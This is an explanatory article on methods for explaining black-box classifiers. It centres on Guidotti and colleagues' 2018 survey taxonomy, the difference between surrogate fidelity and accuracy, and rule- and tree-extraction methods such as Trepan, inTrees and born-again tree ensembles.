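# Classifying methods for explaining black-box decision systems

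## Black boxes, explanations and how they are compared

In machine learning, a black box is a predictive model whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but not understandable by humans. Such models score loan applicants, price insurance and help diagnose patients. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain what these models do, and its researchers have produced hundreds of methods since the 1990s. *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) sorts these methods by the problem they address, the form of their explanations, the type of model they explain and the type of data that model uses.

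A classifier is a function, written $b$, that takes a record and returns a label. If the record holds $m$ features, then $b: X^{(m)} \to Y$, and $b(x)$ is the label for the record $x$. For a loan, $x$ might hold the applicant's income, debts, years with the current employer and number of missed payments, and the label might be "will repay" or "will default". A learning algorithm usually produces $b$. It receives a training set of past loans whose outcomes the lender knows and searches for a function that reproduces those outcomes. The lender then tries the function on a test set of past loans kept out of the training.

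$b$ is a black box because it is secret, complex or both, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes the two. A five-line points table that a lender keeps as a trade secret is a black box to applicants until it is published, though the lender's own staff can easily read it. A deep neural network is a black box even to the people who built it, because nobody can follow that many nested calculations, and it would remain one if it were published.

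Guidotti and colleagues describe an explanation as an "interface" between humans and a decision maker. It must be both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A printout of every weight in a neural network is a perfect proxy, but a loan applicant couldn't understand it. "We looked at your finances" is easy to understand, but it doesn't describe how the network decides. What counts as comprehensible also depends on the reader. Someone deciding whether to grant a loan has time for a longer explanation than someone facing an imminent disaster, and a domain expert may prefer a larger model to a small one.

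People want explanations for different reasons, and not all of these call for the same kind of explanation. A refused applicant may want to contest the decision. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that an explanation helps with this only if its claims can be shown to be false and the decision can still be changed. Developers want to find errors. The Pisa survey retells a story, possibly invented, about a military classifier that distinguished enemy tanks from friendly ones very well in tests but very badly in the field, because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. Scientists hope to get hypotheses from a model, as when a regression links a drug to birth defects and someone then runs a study that could establish a cause. Some firms explain their decisions because the law requires it. When a prediction has no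 significant consequences, as in sorting cat pictures, the survey considers any black box acceptable.

### Global or local, post hoc or by design, agnostic or specific

A global explanation covers every prediction a model can make, and a local explanation covers only one. A lender's risk officer who wants to know how the loan model treats applicants in general needs a global explanation, such as a list of six rules that reproduces most of its decisions. An applicant who was refused a loan needs a local one, such as "debts above 45% of income, and two missed payments".

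Some models provide both global and local explanations. A linear model computes a score by multiplying each feature's value by a weight and adding the results. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) treat the weights as the global explanation and each weight multiplied by the applicant's value as the local one. The two can differ a lot. For example, missed payments may have the largest weight in the model but contribute zero to the score of an applicant who never missed one.

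Post hoc methods explain a model that has already been trained. The bank keeps its black box and adds an explanation, often using a surrogate, a readable model trained to imitate the black box everywhere or near one case. The alternative is to train a readable model from the start, which needs no separate explanation. Lipton cites a technical report in which the credit-scoring company FICO says it trains its credit models with logistic regression (a linear model whose output is a probability), partly because people can interpret the result. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists newer designs for lending, including boosted trees constrained so that the score can only rise, or only fall, as a given feature grows.

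In 2018 FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable model that adds up a separate contribution from each part of the application, and won the competition's Recognition Prize. According to Rudin, the readable models did no worse on that data than the black boxes. She takes this as evidence that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth for tabular data with meaningful features. One competition is too little evidence for such a general claim, but it does show that a lender shouldn't assume the trade-off before trying a readable model.

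Post hoc methods also differ in what they need from the model. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method uses the internals of one type of model. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* illustrates both with a refused loan. Quantitative Input Influence, which works for a wide range of classifiers, measures how much each variable or combination of variables contributed to the refusal. The other method works only for support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary determined by a few training cases called support vectors. It finds the support vectors nearest to the refused applicant and shows how close that person came to getting the loan.

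An agnostic method works on many kinds of model, but its user must be able to query the model. An outsider who has only a fixed list of past decisions can't test how the model would have treated a different applicant. Query access can be enough to approximate a model closely. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 32 medical prediction models, without seeing inside them, and wrote a surrogate for each. Its surrogates accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs on average, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's surrogates, and a run typically took about 15 minutes.

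### Accuracy and fidelity

Those percentages measure agreement with the model. Whether the model is right about patients is a separate matter, and the survey has a separate measure for each. Write $y$ for the true label of a record, $b$ for the black box and $c$ for the surrogate. Then, over a test set,

$$\text{accuracy of } b = \frac{\text{records with } b(x) = y}{\text{all records}}, \qquad \text{fidelity of } c = \frac{\text{records with } c(x) = b(x)}{\text{all records}}.$$

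The true label does not appear in the formula for fidelity.

Take ten past loans. The black box gives the right label for eight of them, and the surrogate gives the same label as the black box for nine. These two numbers do not settle how accurate the surrogate is. There is one loan on which the two models differ, and since only two labels exist, exactly one of the models is right about it. If that is the black box, the surrogate has one more error and gets seven right. If it is the surrogate, it gets nine right. It can't get eight. Both cases are set out here, with R for "repays" and D for "defaults":

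| Loan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right | Same as black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | R | R | R | R | R | R | D | D | D | D | | |
| Black box | R | R | R | R | R | R | D | D | R | R | 8 | 10 |
| Surrogate differing on loan 1 | D | R | R | R | R | R | D | D | R | R | 7 | 9 |
| Surrogate differing on loan 10 | R | R | R | R | R | R | D | D | R | D | 9 | 9 |

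A surrogate with perfect fidelity would get eight right, because it would repeat both of the black box's mistakes. High fidelity may therefore just mean a good copy of a wrong model. Such a copy is useful for some purposes, such as looking for the black box's errors. An auditor doing this is worse off with the surrogate that gets nine right, because its correct answer on loan 10 hides an error that the black box makes.

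A surrogate can closely match a model's predictions yet predict the real outcome less accurately than the model does. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate had an $R^2$ (the share of variation in a target that a model accounts for) of 0.92 against the network's predictions, but only 0.67 against the true costs. The network scored 0.87 against the true costs. A linear regression trained directly on the data scored 0.78, so it was a better readable predictor of costs than the surrogate.

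Eshbaugh's test on California house prices is even more similar to the case of the ten loans. He trained a network on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, and a linear surrogate matched the network about equally well there and in the richest tenth ($R^2$ of roughly 0.65 in both). The surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range but better in the richest tenth.

Fidelity also depends on which cases one counts. For models that return probabilities, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measures disagreement as the average squared difference between the surrogate $g$ and the black box $f$,

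$$D_{\mu}(g, f) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\left[(g(X) - f(X))^2\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs over which one checks. A surrogate built for one applicant may match the black box closely for similar applicants and badly for everyone else, and both results are correct for their own $\mu$. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods that traces this kind of comparison back to 1995, accordingly lists a local version, computed only in a neighbourhood of the case in question. It also notes that some researchers compute fidelity per class when one label is rare. The reason is easy to see with loans: if a lender's model approves 95 applicants in 100, a "surrogate" that always answers "approve" has a fidelity of 95% and explains nothing.

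Rudin has two objections to relying on fidelity at all. The first is that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and someone reading a particular explanation may not know whether their case is in that 10%. The second is that a surrogate that always agreed with the black box could replace it. The first objection seems strongest for local explanations that someone will act on, since a risk officer who wants only the broad pattern can tolerate some error.

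Her second objection is more fundamental, because better agreement doesn't remove it. Two models can give nearly identical answers using different features. Suppose the black box uses income and debts, and both correlate with the applicant's postcode. A surrogate built on postcode might then have very high fidelity but falsely indicate that the postcode caused the refusal. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and counting matching outputs does not measure it.

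### Readable models and their size

A surrogate model, like one designed to be transparent, is only useful if people can read it. The survey names decision trees, rules and linear models as the three types that researchers generally accept as readable.

A decision tree tests one condition at a time (such as "income is below 20,000") and sends the record down the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. Every path from the root to a leaf is an if-then rule, and each record follows exactly one path. Rules can also be used without a tree. Two rules may then apply to the same record and give different labels, so the model needs a way to settle conflicts. One common way is to put the rules in order and apply the first one that matches, but then a reader can't interpret the fifth rule without checking that the first four don't apply. Linear models show the sign and size of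 each feature's contribution. They are easiest to read when they are sparse, meaning that most of the weights are zero and the reader can ignore those features.

Researchers mostly measure the complexity of these models by size: the depth of a tree, the number of rules or conditions, or the number of non-zero weights. Guidotti and colleagues call this a rough approximation, but it does reflect the main problem, which is that a readable type of model becomes unreadable as it grows. As *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) points out, a complete binary tree of height $h$ holds $2^h$ rules. A tree of height 3 therefore has 8 rules, one of height 10 has 1,024, and one of height 20 has more than a million.

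The path for one applicant grows much more slowly than the whole tree. In the tree of height 10 it has only ten questions, so a refused applicant can still follow the reasons for one refusal when the risk officer can no longer grasp the tree as a whole. Lipton makes a related distinction between the total size of a model and the work of computing one prediction, and concludes that no type of model is readable in itself, since a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise notes that a person can work through a network with a single neuron by hand, but not a very long set of rules. In practice, researchers simply limit the size of the model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limited the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them readable.

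Experiments have tested how the size of an explanation affects the people using it. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave online participants, 367 of whom remained after screening, sets of rules about the food and medicine of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. Longer rule sets added about 10 seconds to the time for a correct answer, and newly defined concepts added up to about 20. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect. People were also slower when a concept got its own name and definition than when the longer wording stayed inside the rule, so shortening rules by defining new terms can slow readers down. None of these changes significantly affected the share of correct answers, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy ahead of speed.

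In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its weights, but the predictions were the same throughout. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw all eight weights were worst, behind even those who saw none, although a model with eight non-zero weights is small by any of the usual measures. In most of the experiments, seeing the weights also made people less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment. This difference nearly vanished when a note on the screen pointed out what was unusual.

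## The 2018 classification by problem, explanation, model and data

In 2018 researchers still disagreed about what an explanation is and what makes a model readable. Guidotti and colleagues at the University of Pisa and Italy's National Research Council found "many ad hoc scattered results" in the literature and no systematic classification of them. A typical paper presented a method for one situation and used its own, often implicit, definition of an explanation. Machine-learning researchers mostly tried to describe how a black box works, while data-mining researchers wanted reasons for its decisions, even without knowing how it worked inside.

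Earlier overviews covered only parts of the field. In 1995, for example, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle surveyed ways to extract rules from neural networks and compared them on criteria such as the quality of the rules and how much computation it took to extract them. Guidotti and colleagues wanted a survey closer to a catalogue, in which researchers could look up methods by problem, type of black box and desired explanation. They published it in *ACM Computing Surveys* in August 2018, and used the term "explanator" for the form an explanation takes.

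In this classification, "problem" means what someone has to explain, such as a whole model or a single outcome, rather than the field in which people use the model. The survey's medical examples therefore fall under different problems. A decision tree that imitates a random forest for depression screening comes under model explanation, a method for tracing a brain-signal classifier's output to its neural sources comes under outcome explanation, and a rule list that predicts strokes comes under transparent design. Similarly, a single lender can face all four problems with its loan decisions. The survey's wording can be confusing, because one passage refers to methods for "a particular problem (e.g., medical cases)".

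### The four problems in symbols

As before, $b$ is the black box. $D = \{X, Y\}$ is a dataset of records $X$ with their true labels $Y$, and $f$ is the explanation method. The formulas below come from Guidotti and colleagues' early 2018 preprint, and the journal version changes some of them.

Model explanation means finding a readable model that imitates the whole black box:

$$f(b, D) = c_g, \qquad \varepsilon_g(c_g) = E.$$

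The method takes the black box and some data and returns a global surrogate, $c_g$. A second function, $\varepsilon_g$, turns the surrogate into the explanation $E$ that someone reads. This second step is often trivial, because the surrogate is a decision tree and the explanation is a drawing of it. But the lender could also reduce the tree to a list of the most important features, for a reader who doesn't want to work through the branches.

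Outcome explanation means giving the reasons for one prediction:

$$f(b, D) = c_l, \qquad \varepsilon_l(b, c_l, x) = e.$$

Here $x$ is one record, such as a refused loan application, and $c_l$ is a local surrogate. If the surrogate is a small decision tree, the explanation $e$ might be the path that the application follows through it.

In the preprint's formula, $x$ enters only in the second step, which suggests that the same local surrogate could be used for every applicant. The journal version corrects this by writing $c_l = f(b, x)$, so that the method builds a surrogate for the record being explained. For model explanation, it also replaces $D$ with $X$, because a method that can query the black box for labels doesn't need the true ones. $X$ can be empty if the method generates all its records.

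Inspection means producing a picture or text that shows some aspect of how the black box behaves:

$$f(b, D) = v.$$

The result $v$ might be a curve showing how the predicted chance of repayment changes with income. There is no surrogate, so a reader can't use the curve to work out the label of a new application.

Transparent design means training a readable model from the start:

$$\mathcal{L}_c(D) = c.$$

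$\mathcal{L}_c$ is a learning algorithm and $c$ is the readable model it produces. The formula contains no black box $b$ whose predictions could substitute for the true labels, so training requires the true labels. Fidelity has no meaning here because there is no black box to imitate. If $c$ is a tree, the whole tree is the global explanation and one path is the local one.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts expect from explanations, cites the survey only for the distinctions between global and local methods and between model-specific and model-agnostic ones. These are enough for a study of local, model-agnostic methods, but they don't separate a surrogate from a plot, or a method that explains a black box from one that avoids using a black box.

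### Explanators, black boxes and data types

Guidotti and colleagues distinguish eight explanators. The right-hand column counts how often each occurs in the journal version's tables:

| Explanator | What the reader gets | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | A tree of conditions that ends in labels | 15 |
| Decision rules | A set or list of if-then rules | 17 |
| Feature importance | A number for each feature's contribution | 12 |
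| Saliency mask | A heatmap or highlighting of the parts of an image or text that mattered | 14 |
| Sensitivity analysis | A measure or chart of how the output varies with the inputs | 5 |
| Partial dependence plot | A curve of the output against one or a few features | 5 |
| Prototype selection | A typical example that resembles the case | 2 |
| Activation maximization | An input that strongly activates a particular neuron | 7 |

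The list mixes things a person reads, such as decision trees, with computational procedures, such as sensitivity analysis, whose result may well be a number for each feature. This mixture causes problems when someone uses the tables to find a method, as the Integrated Gradients example below shows.

The main types of black box are:

- Neural network: layers of connected units, with weights that a learning algorithm adjusts.
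- Deep neural network: a neural network with more layers or more elaborate units. The survey separates the two on these grounds alone.
- Tree ensemble: many decision trees whose predictions the model combines, as in a random forest.
- Support vector machine: a boundary between classes that leaves the widest possible margin.
- Agnostic: any type of black box.

The journal version adds a category for other non-linear models, with a single entry. There are three types of data:

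- Tabular: records that all have the same features, each a number, a category or a yes-or-no value.
- Image: labelled pictures.
- Text: labelled documents or passages, as in spam detection.

A method that works on all three data types gets the label "any". Guidotti and colleagues found almost no methods for other data, such as sequences or networks, except two for recordings of brain activity. The survey's text describes such recordings as roughly tabular, but its table lists one of the two methods under images.

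### Reverse engineering

Most methods that explain an existing black box use what the survey calls reverse engineering. An analyst feeds records to the black box and trains a surrogate on the labels it returns instead of the true ones. For example, a lender could run 10,000 past applications through the black box and fit a decision tree to the resulting labels, ignoring who repaid.

An ordinary tree learner has fewer records left after every split, so it chooses the lowest branches on little evidence. A method that can query the black box has the advantage that it can generate more records for those branches and have the black box label them. Guidotti and colleagues report an experiment by Johansson and Niklasson (2009), who grew decision trees to imitate a group of neural networks. Trees based only on the original training data were the least accurate on the test data, and trees based on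 both the original data and the networks' labels were significantly more accurate. Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate, however, predicted costs worse than a regression trained directly on them. Imitating a black box can therefore either help or hurt accuracy. The two results are compatible because Johansson and Niklasson's better trees also used the true labels.

Generated records can be uninformative, however. A change to an image that no human would notice can completely change a deep network's output, so random changes may reveal little about how the network treats normal pictures. The survey concludes that methods for images and text should in theory avoid completely random changes, but notes that some use them in practice. Tables have a similar problem. A poorly designed generator might produce a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years at the same employer, and the black box's output for that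 person would be of little interest.

In its pure form, reverse engineering is model-agnostic. Researchers who extract rules from models call such methods pedagogical and model-specific ones decompositional. The survey takes the two terms from a comparison of ways to extract rules from support vector machines for credit scoring. G-REX, a pedagogical method, evolves rules that reproduce the labels given by any model. A decompositional method by Fung and colleagues converts the boundary of a linear support vector machine into non-overlapping rules by solving a series of optimisation problems, so it can't be used on a model without such a boundary.

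In the survey's tables, a tick under "General" means that the method is pedagogical, so it would work on any black box. A tick under "Random" means that it makes random changes to the data.

The "agnostic" label for the black box depends on what a method's inventors set out to explain, while "General" depends on what the method needs. In the preprint's table, eight methods listed under neural networks or tree ensembles have a tick under "General". One is Trepan, which rewrites a neural network as a decision tree. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) classifies Trepan as model-specific because its inventors designed it for neural networks. The two surveys share three authors. The 2018 tick is more useful to someone choosing a method, because they need to know whether the method would run on their model.

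### Two look-ups

Suppose a lender has a random forest that scores tabular loan applications, and its risk officer wants rules that describe the whole model. This is a model explanation problem, a category with 25 entries in the journal version. Seven of these use decision rules, and only one of the seven, inTrees, is for tree ensembles. It collects rules from the individual trees and prunes them. It also works for boosted trees, so the lender could keep using it after switching to them.

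That search is too narrow because it misses two of the seven rule methods, G-REX and REFNE, which are listed under neural networks but have a tick under "General" in the preprint. They should therefore also work on a random forest, and according to the survey's text, G-REX's inventors later used it on tree ensembles. Searching for methods that are either general or for tree ensembles gives three candidates.

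Suppose the lender wants to give a refused applicant a reason, using a method that will still work if the lender replaces its model next year. The problem is outcome explanation and the black box is agnostic. The table in the preprint by Guidotti and colleagues lists only two such methods, LIME and MES (the Model Explanation System). LIME fits a simple linear model near the applicant and returns feature weights. MES searches for a simple logical statement that explains the prediction. The choice therefore depends on whether the applicant should get weights or a rule. The table also shows that code was available for LIME but not for MES, so most lenders may well have chosen LIME for that reason.

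In the journal version, the same search gives seven results. If the lender wants a rule, it still has to choose between MES, Anchors and LORE, and the table doesn't help much because it has no column for fidelity or for how well people understood the explanations. The survey's text describes LORE as an improvement on LIME and Anchors in both performance and clarity. But the same six people wrote the survey and the LORE paper, so it would be better to see an independent comparison before relying on this claim.

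### Where the entries cluster

The preprint has 54 entries and the journal version has 77. Three methods appear under two problems in the journal version, so it lists 74 different methods. The last four columns below divide the journal's entries by data type:

| Problem | Preprint | Journal | Tabular | Image | Text | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | 22 | 25 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
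| Outcome explanation | 7 | 22 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Inspection | 13 | 20 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Transparent design | 12 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 54 | 77 | 49 | 18 | 2 | 8 |

The number of entries under outcome explanation tripled within months, but the increase is a poor measure of the field's growth. Of the 15 new entries, only Anchors and LORE date from 2018. The other 13 methods already existed when the preprint came out, but it either omitted them, by oversight or by choice, or listed them elsewhere. The counts are best treated as a sample of the literature, and small differences between them are probably not meaningful.

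Almost all of the 25 model explanation entries are for tabular data, and 14 date from before 2010. Nine target tree ensembles and eight target ordinary neural networks, but none is specifically for deep networks. Of the 22 outcome explanation entries, only one is older than 2010, and 12 are for deep networks. All 11 of the image methods for outcome explanation produce saliency masks.

The twenty inspection entries fall into two groups. Ten use sensitivity analysis or partial dependence plots, nine of them on tabular data. The other ten are for deep networks, seven of them on images. Seven of the ten transparent design entries use rule learning.

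The type of data largely determines the type of explanation, probably because trees and rules are readable only if their features mean something. A person can understand the condition "income below 20,000" but not "pixel 4,012 brighter than 0.3". Guidotti and colleagues similarly say that the usual readable models can't be applied directly to images and text. A heatmap avoids this problem because it relies on the viewer to recognise what is in the highlighted area. But each heatmap explains only one image, which is probably why there are so many local methods for images and no global surrogates.

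### Methods on the border

Integrated Gradients attributes a deep network's prediction to the input features. Given one loan application, for example, it returns a number for each feature's contribution to the network's output. Guidotti and colleagues list it under inspection, with sensitivity analysis as its explanator, although by the survey's definitions it looks like outcome explanation by feature importance. They list DeepLIFT, which does a very similar job for the same type of network and the same types of data, under outcome explanation, with feature importance as its explanator. Someone who looks up feature importance for a single prediction of a deep network will therefore find DeepLIFT and miss Integrated Gradients.

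The survey makes the same mistake with two other methods. It classes Quantitative Input Influence, which can show how much each variable contributed to a loan refusal, under model inspection, although it describes the output as "the feature importance for outcome predictions". It does the same with a method by Baehrens and colleagues that highlights the most influential features for one case, even though it calls this method an inspection for outcome explanation. Three of the five sensitivity-analysis entries thus explain single outcomes.

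Other entries are doubtful for different reasons. TreeView approximates a deep network with a surrogate decision tree, which fits the definition of model explanation, but it is listed under inspection because the tree is treated as a visualisation. A method by Tolomei and colleagues finds changes to a record that would turn a random forest's answer from negative to positive. It is listed under model explanation, although it seems to deal with one record at a time. All nine entries for tree ensembles are under that heading, so an applicant refused by a random forest would find no method specific to tree ensembles under outcome explanation.

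The survey acknowledges, in discussing saliency masks and activation maximization, that the boundaries between its categories are not sharp, and it lists two image methods under both outcome explanation and inspection. Some classifications also changed between the preprint and the journal version. A game-theoretic method for explaining individual predictions moved from transparent design to outcome explanation, and a method for reconstructing images from a network's internal representations moved from transparent design to inspection.

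Some methods also don't fit the survey's definitions. Outcome explanation requires a local predictor $c_l$. The survey treats a saliency mask as such a predictor, but a mask is only part of the original image or text and doesn't return labels, so the fidelity formula doesn't apply to it. This affects 12 of the 22 entries. Model explanation requires a global predictor, but according to the survey, the agnostic methods for it don't return a specific one. The formulas describe surrogates well but fit feature weights and heatmaps only loosely, and those two forms make up about a third of all the entries.

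Bodria and colleagues dropped inspection as a separate category. They sort post hoc methods into global and local, and group them by type of explanation. They also made counterfactual explanations a separate type. The 2018 list has no label for these, so LORE counts only as a rule method, although it returns both a rule and the changes that would have led to a different outcome.

### What the scheme assumes

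The survey describes all four problems as "specific cases of the general classification problems". The journal version allows the output to be a continuous number, but it still measures fidelity by counting exact matches. That is a poor measure for an insurer's model that predicts costs, because a surrogate that predicts 1,001 when the black box predicts 1,000 would count as wrong. For systems that rank items, such as recommender systems, the survey refers readers to other work.

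The scheme also assumes that the features are known. Guidotti and colleagues point out that a black box might use more information than the user gives it, for example by linking an applicant's answers to other data sources. Suppose a lender secretly buys data on where its applicants shop. An outsider who builds a surrogate from the application form can explain refusals only by what is on the form, and may blame income for a decision that depended on shopping habits. As with the surrogate built on postcodes, high fidelity would not reveal this error.

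The third assumption concerns whether the user can query the black box at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions. The survey raises this question but sets it aside because too little literature addressed it. As a result, no column shows whether a method needs new queries. A tick under "General" means only that inputs and outputs are enough, not that a fixed list of them is. A tick under "Random" suggests that a method needs new queries, since a method that alters records usually has to query the black box on the altered versions. But methods without that tick may need them too. Trepan has no tick under "Random" in the preprint's table, although the survey describes it as querying the network on any number of records at each split. An auditor with only a list of past decisions would have to read the original papers to find out which methods they could use.

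## A neural network rewritten as a decision tree

Trepan, an algorithm from 1996, turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. It is the oldest tree-based method that the Pisa survey lists under model explanation. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik used what the survey calls reverse engineering, training the tree on records labelled by the network.

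### How Trepan grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, Trepan, builds a decision tree that imitates a neural network, which they call an oracle. Suppose a bank's network labels loan applications "repay" or "default". Trepan first replaces the true outcomes of past loans with the network's labels. It then grows the tree from the root, and at each node it generates more applications for the network to label.

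These applications must meet every condition on the path to the node. If the conditions are "income below 20,000" and "at least one missed payment", Trepan draws a random value for every feature within those limits. It draws each value from that feature's distribution in the training data, using observed frequencies for categories and a smoothed curve for continuous features. In the original experiments, Trepan considered at least 1,000 real and invented records before every split. Because it models each feature separately, it ignores correlations between them. It could well invent a 19-year-old with 30 years at the same employer, and then choose a split based partly on how the network classifies such applicants.

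Trepan's splits can be $m$-of-$n$ tests, which are true if at least $m$ of $n$ conditions hold. An example is "at least 2 of these 3: debts above 45% of income, two missed payments, less than a year in the current job". A tree with one condition per node needs five nodes to express this. To find such a test, Trepan starts with the single condition that best separates the labels. It then tries adding conditions one at a time, either leaving $m$ unchanged or raising it by one. This search is greedy, so it can miss the best test.

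Most tree learners finish one branch before they start the next. Trepan instead expands whichever node $n$ has the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of all records that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those records. Summed over all the leaves, these values give the tree's total disagreement with the network, so Trepan always works on the leaf that contributes most to it. For example, a leaf that receives 40% of applicants and has a fidelity of 95% scores 0.02. A leaf that receives 5% of applicants and has a fidelity of only 70% scores 0.015, so it has to wait, even though the tree describes the network much worse there.

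A node remains a leaf if nearly all records that reach it get the same label. With Craven and Shavlik's settings, there must be less than a 5% chance that the most common label covers under 95% of those records. About 60 records with identical labels are enough, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. The user also sets a maximum number of internal nodes, which was 15 in the experiments.

### The original experiments

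Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four datasets: heart disease patients, votes in the US Congress, and two sets of DNA sequences, in which the task was to recognise promoters (sequences that start the reading of a gene) or protein-coding regions. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data. The last two columns count the tests in each tree, with the number of separate conditions in Trepan's tests in brackets:

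| Dataset | Records | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | C4.5 tests | Trepan tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 (20.8) |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 (23.8) |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 (36.0) |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 (20.8) |

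Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, and the difference was significant on all but the promoters. They were also more accurate than the trees from ID2-of-3, which learns m-of-n trees directly from the data, so m-of-n tests can't be the only reason for Trepan's advantage. On protein coding the gain in accuracy was small, but the tree had 10 tests instead of 155. Craven and Shavlik argue from these counts that Trepan's trees are as comprehensible as ordinary ones. They didn't test this on readers, and on the promoters Trepan's tree had twice as many conditions as C4.5's.

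The promoter tree classified the DNA sequences correctly more often than it matched the network's predictions. It disagreed with the network on 14.3% of sequences, and the network was 3 percentage points more accurate. Since there were only two labels, the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of sequences, while the network was right and the tree wrong on about 8.7%. The network misclassified 9.4% of sequences in total, so the tree failed to reproduce more than half of its errors. The tree would therefore be a poor tool for finding the network's errors, although it would be a decent classifier.

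### Methods that look inside the model

Trepan needs only a model's outputs, so it also works on other black boxes. Craven and Shavlik mention nearest-neighbour classifiers, and Guidotti and colleagues describe a later comparison that applied it to support vector machines.

Decompositional methods use the network's internals instead. One early group treats every hidden unit as either on or off, finds the combinations of inputs that turn it on, and writes them as rules. In Craven and Shavlik's earlier work, this usually produced rule sets far too complex to understand. *Bern2Edge* (2026) describes DeepRED as extending the approach to deep networks by using decision trees to describe the hidden units and extracting rules layer by layer. ECLAIRE is a more scalable successor.

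These methods derive their rules from the network's own calculations, so the rules should be more faithful to the network than rules fitted to its outputs. But the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of attributes. According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), these methods typically work only on very small networks.

Support vector machines have their own decompositional methods, such as SVM+P. It uses clustering to find a typical point for each class, combines that point with the support vectors to draw ellipsoids around regions of the class, and converts the ellipsoids into if-then rules. SVM+P doesn't work on neural networks because they have no support vectors.

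inTrees collects rules from the trees in an ensemble, scores each rule by its error, its length and the number of training records it covers, and removes redundant conditions. It then builds an ordered list by repeatedly choosing the rule with the lowest error on the records not yet covered. It measures error against the true outcomes, so it doesn't guarantee that the list will agree with the ensemble.

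*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods on 67 datasets, with most of the methods limited to small models. On the 39 classification datasets, inTrees had the best average rank for agreement with the random forest. On the 28 datasets with a continuous outcome, it was one of the two worst methods at predicting that outcome. SLIM, which needs only the forest's predictions and fits a tree with a linear model in each leaf, agreed best with the forest on 23 of those 28 datasets.

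Depending on a model's internals can cause problems even within one type of model. The inTrees software reads random forests from one R package, and Mairhöfer and colleagues had to adapt it to forests from another. CRAN, the main archive of R packages, removed inTrees in January 2026 because of unresolved problems. A bank that relied on it might have to maintain the code itself.

### A tree identical to the forest

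In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) wanted a single tree that gives the same answer as a forest for every possible input. The phrase "born-again trees" comes from Breiman and Shang (1996), who trained a tree on data generated by an ensemble, but their tree only approximated the ensemble.

An exact copy is possible because a forest contains a finite number of thresholds. Together they cut the space of inputs into boxes, and the forest's answer is constant within each box. The minimum depth $\Phi$ of a tree that reproduces the forest on a region $R$ is zero if all boxes in $R$ have the same answer. Otherwise it is

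$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{cuts}} \left[1 + \max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}), \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\}\right].$$

The algorithm evaluates this formula, stores the result for each region and skips cuts that can't improve on the best one so far. The number of boxes is the main obstacle, because eight features with nine thresholds each already give 100 million. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Even checking that a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard.

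The experiments used small forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023) proves that a single tree with $(s+1)^{\ell} - 1$ tests is always enough to match $\ell$ trees with $s$ tests each on their training data. For ten trees with seven tests each, that is over a billion tests. In the experiments, the exact single trees of minimum depth had 567 leaves on average across six datasets, compared with 51 for all ten trees of the forest combined. On breast cancer data, the minimum-depth tree had about 2,279 leaves, and even the tree with the fewest possible leaves had about 890.

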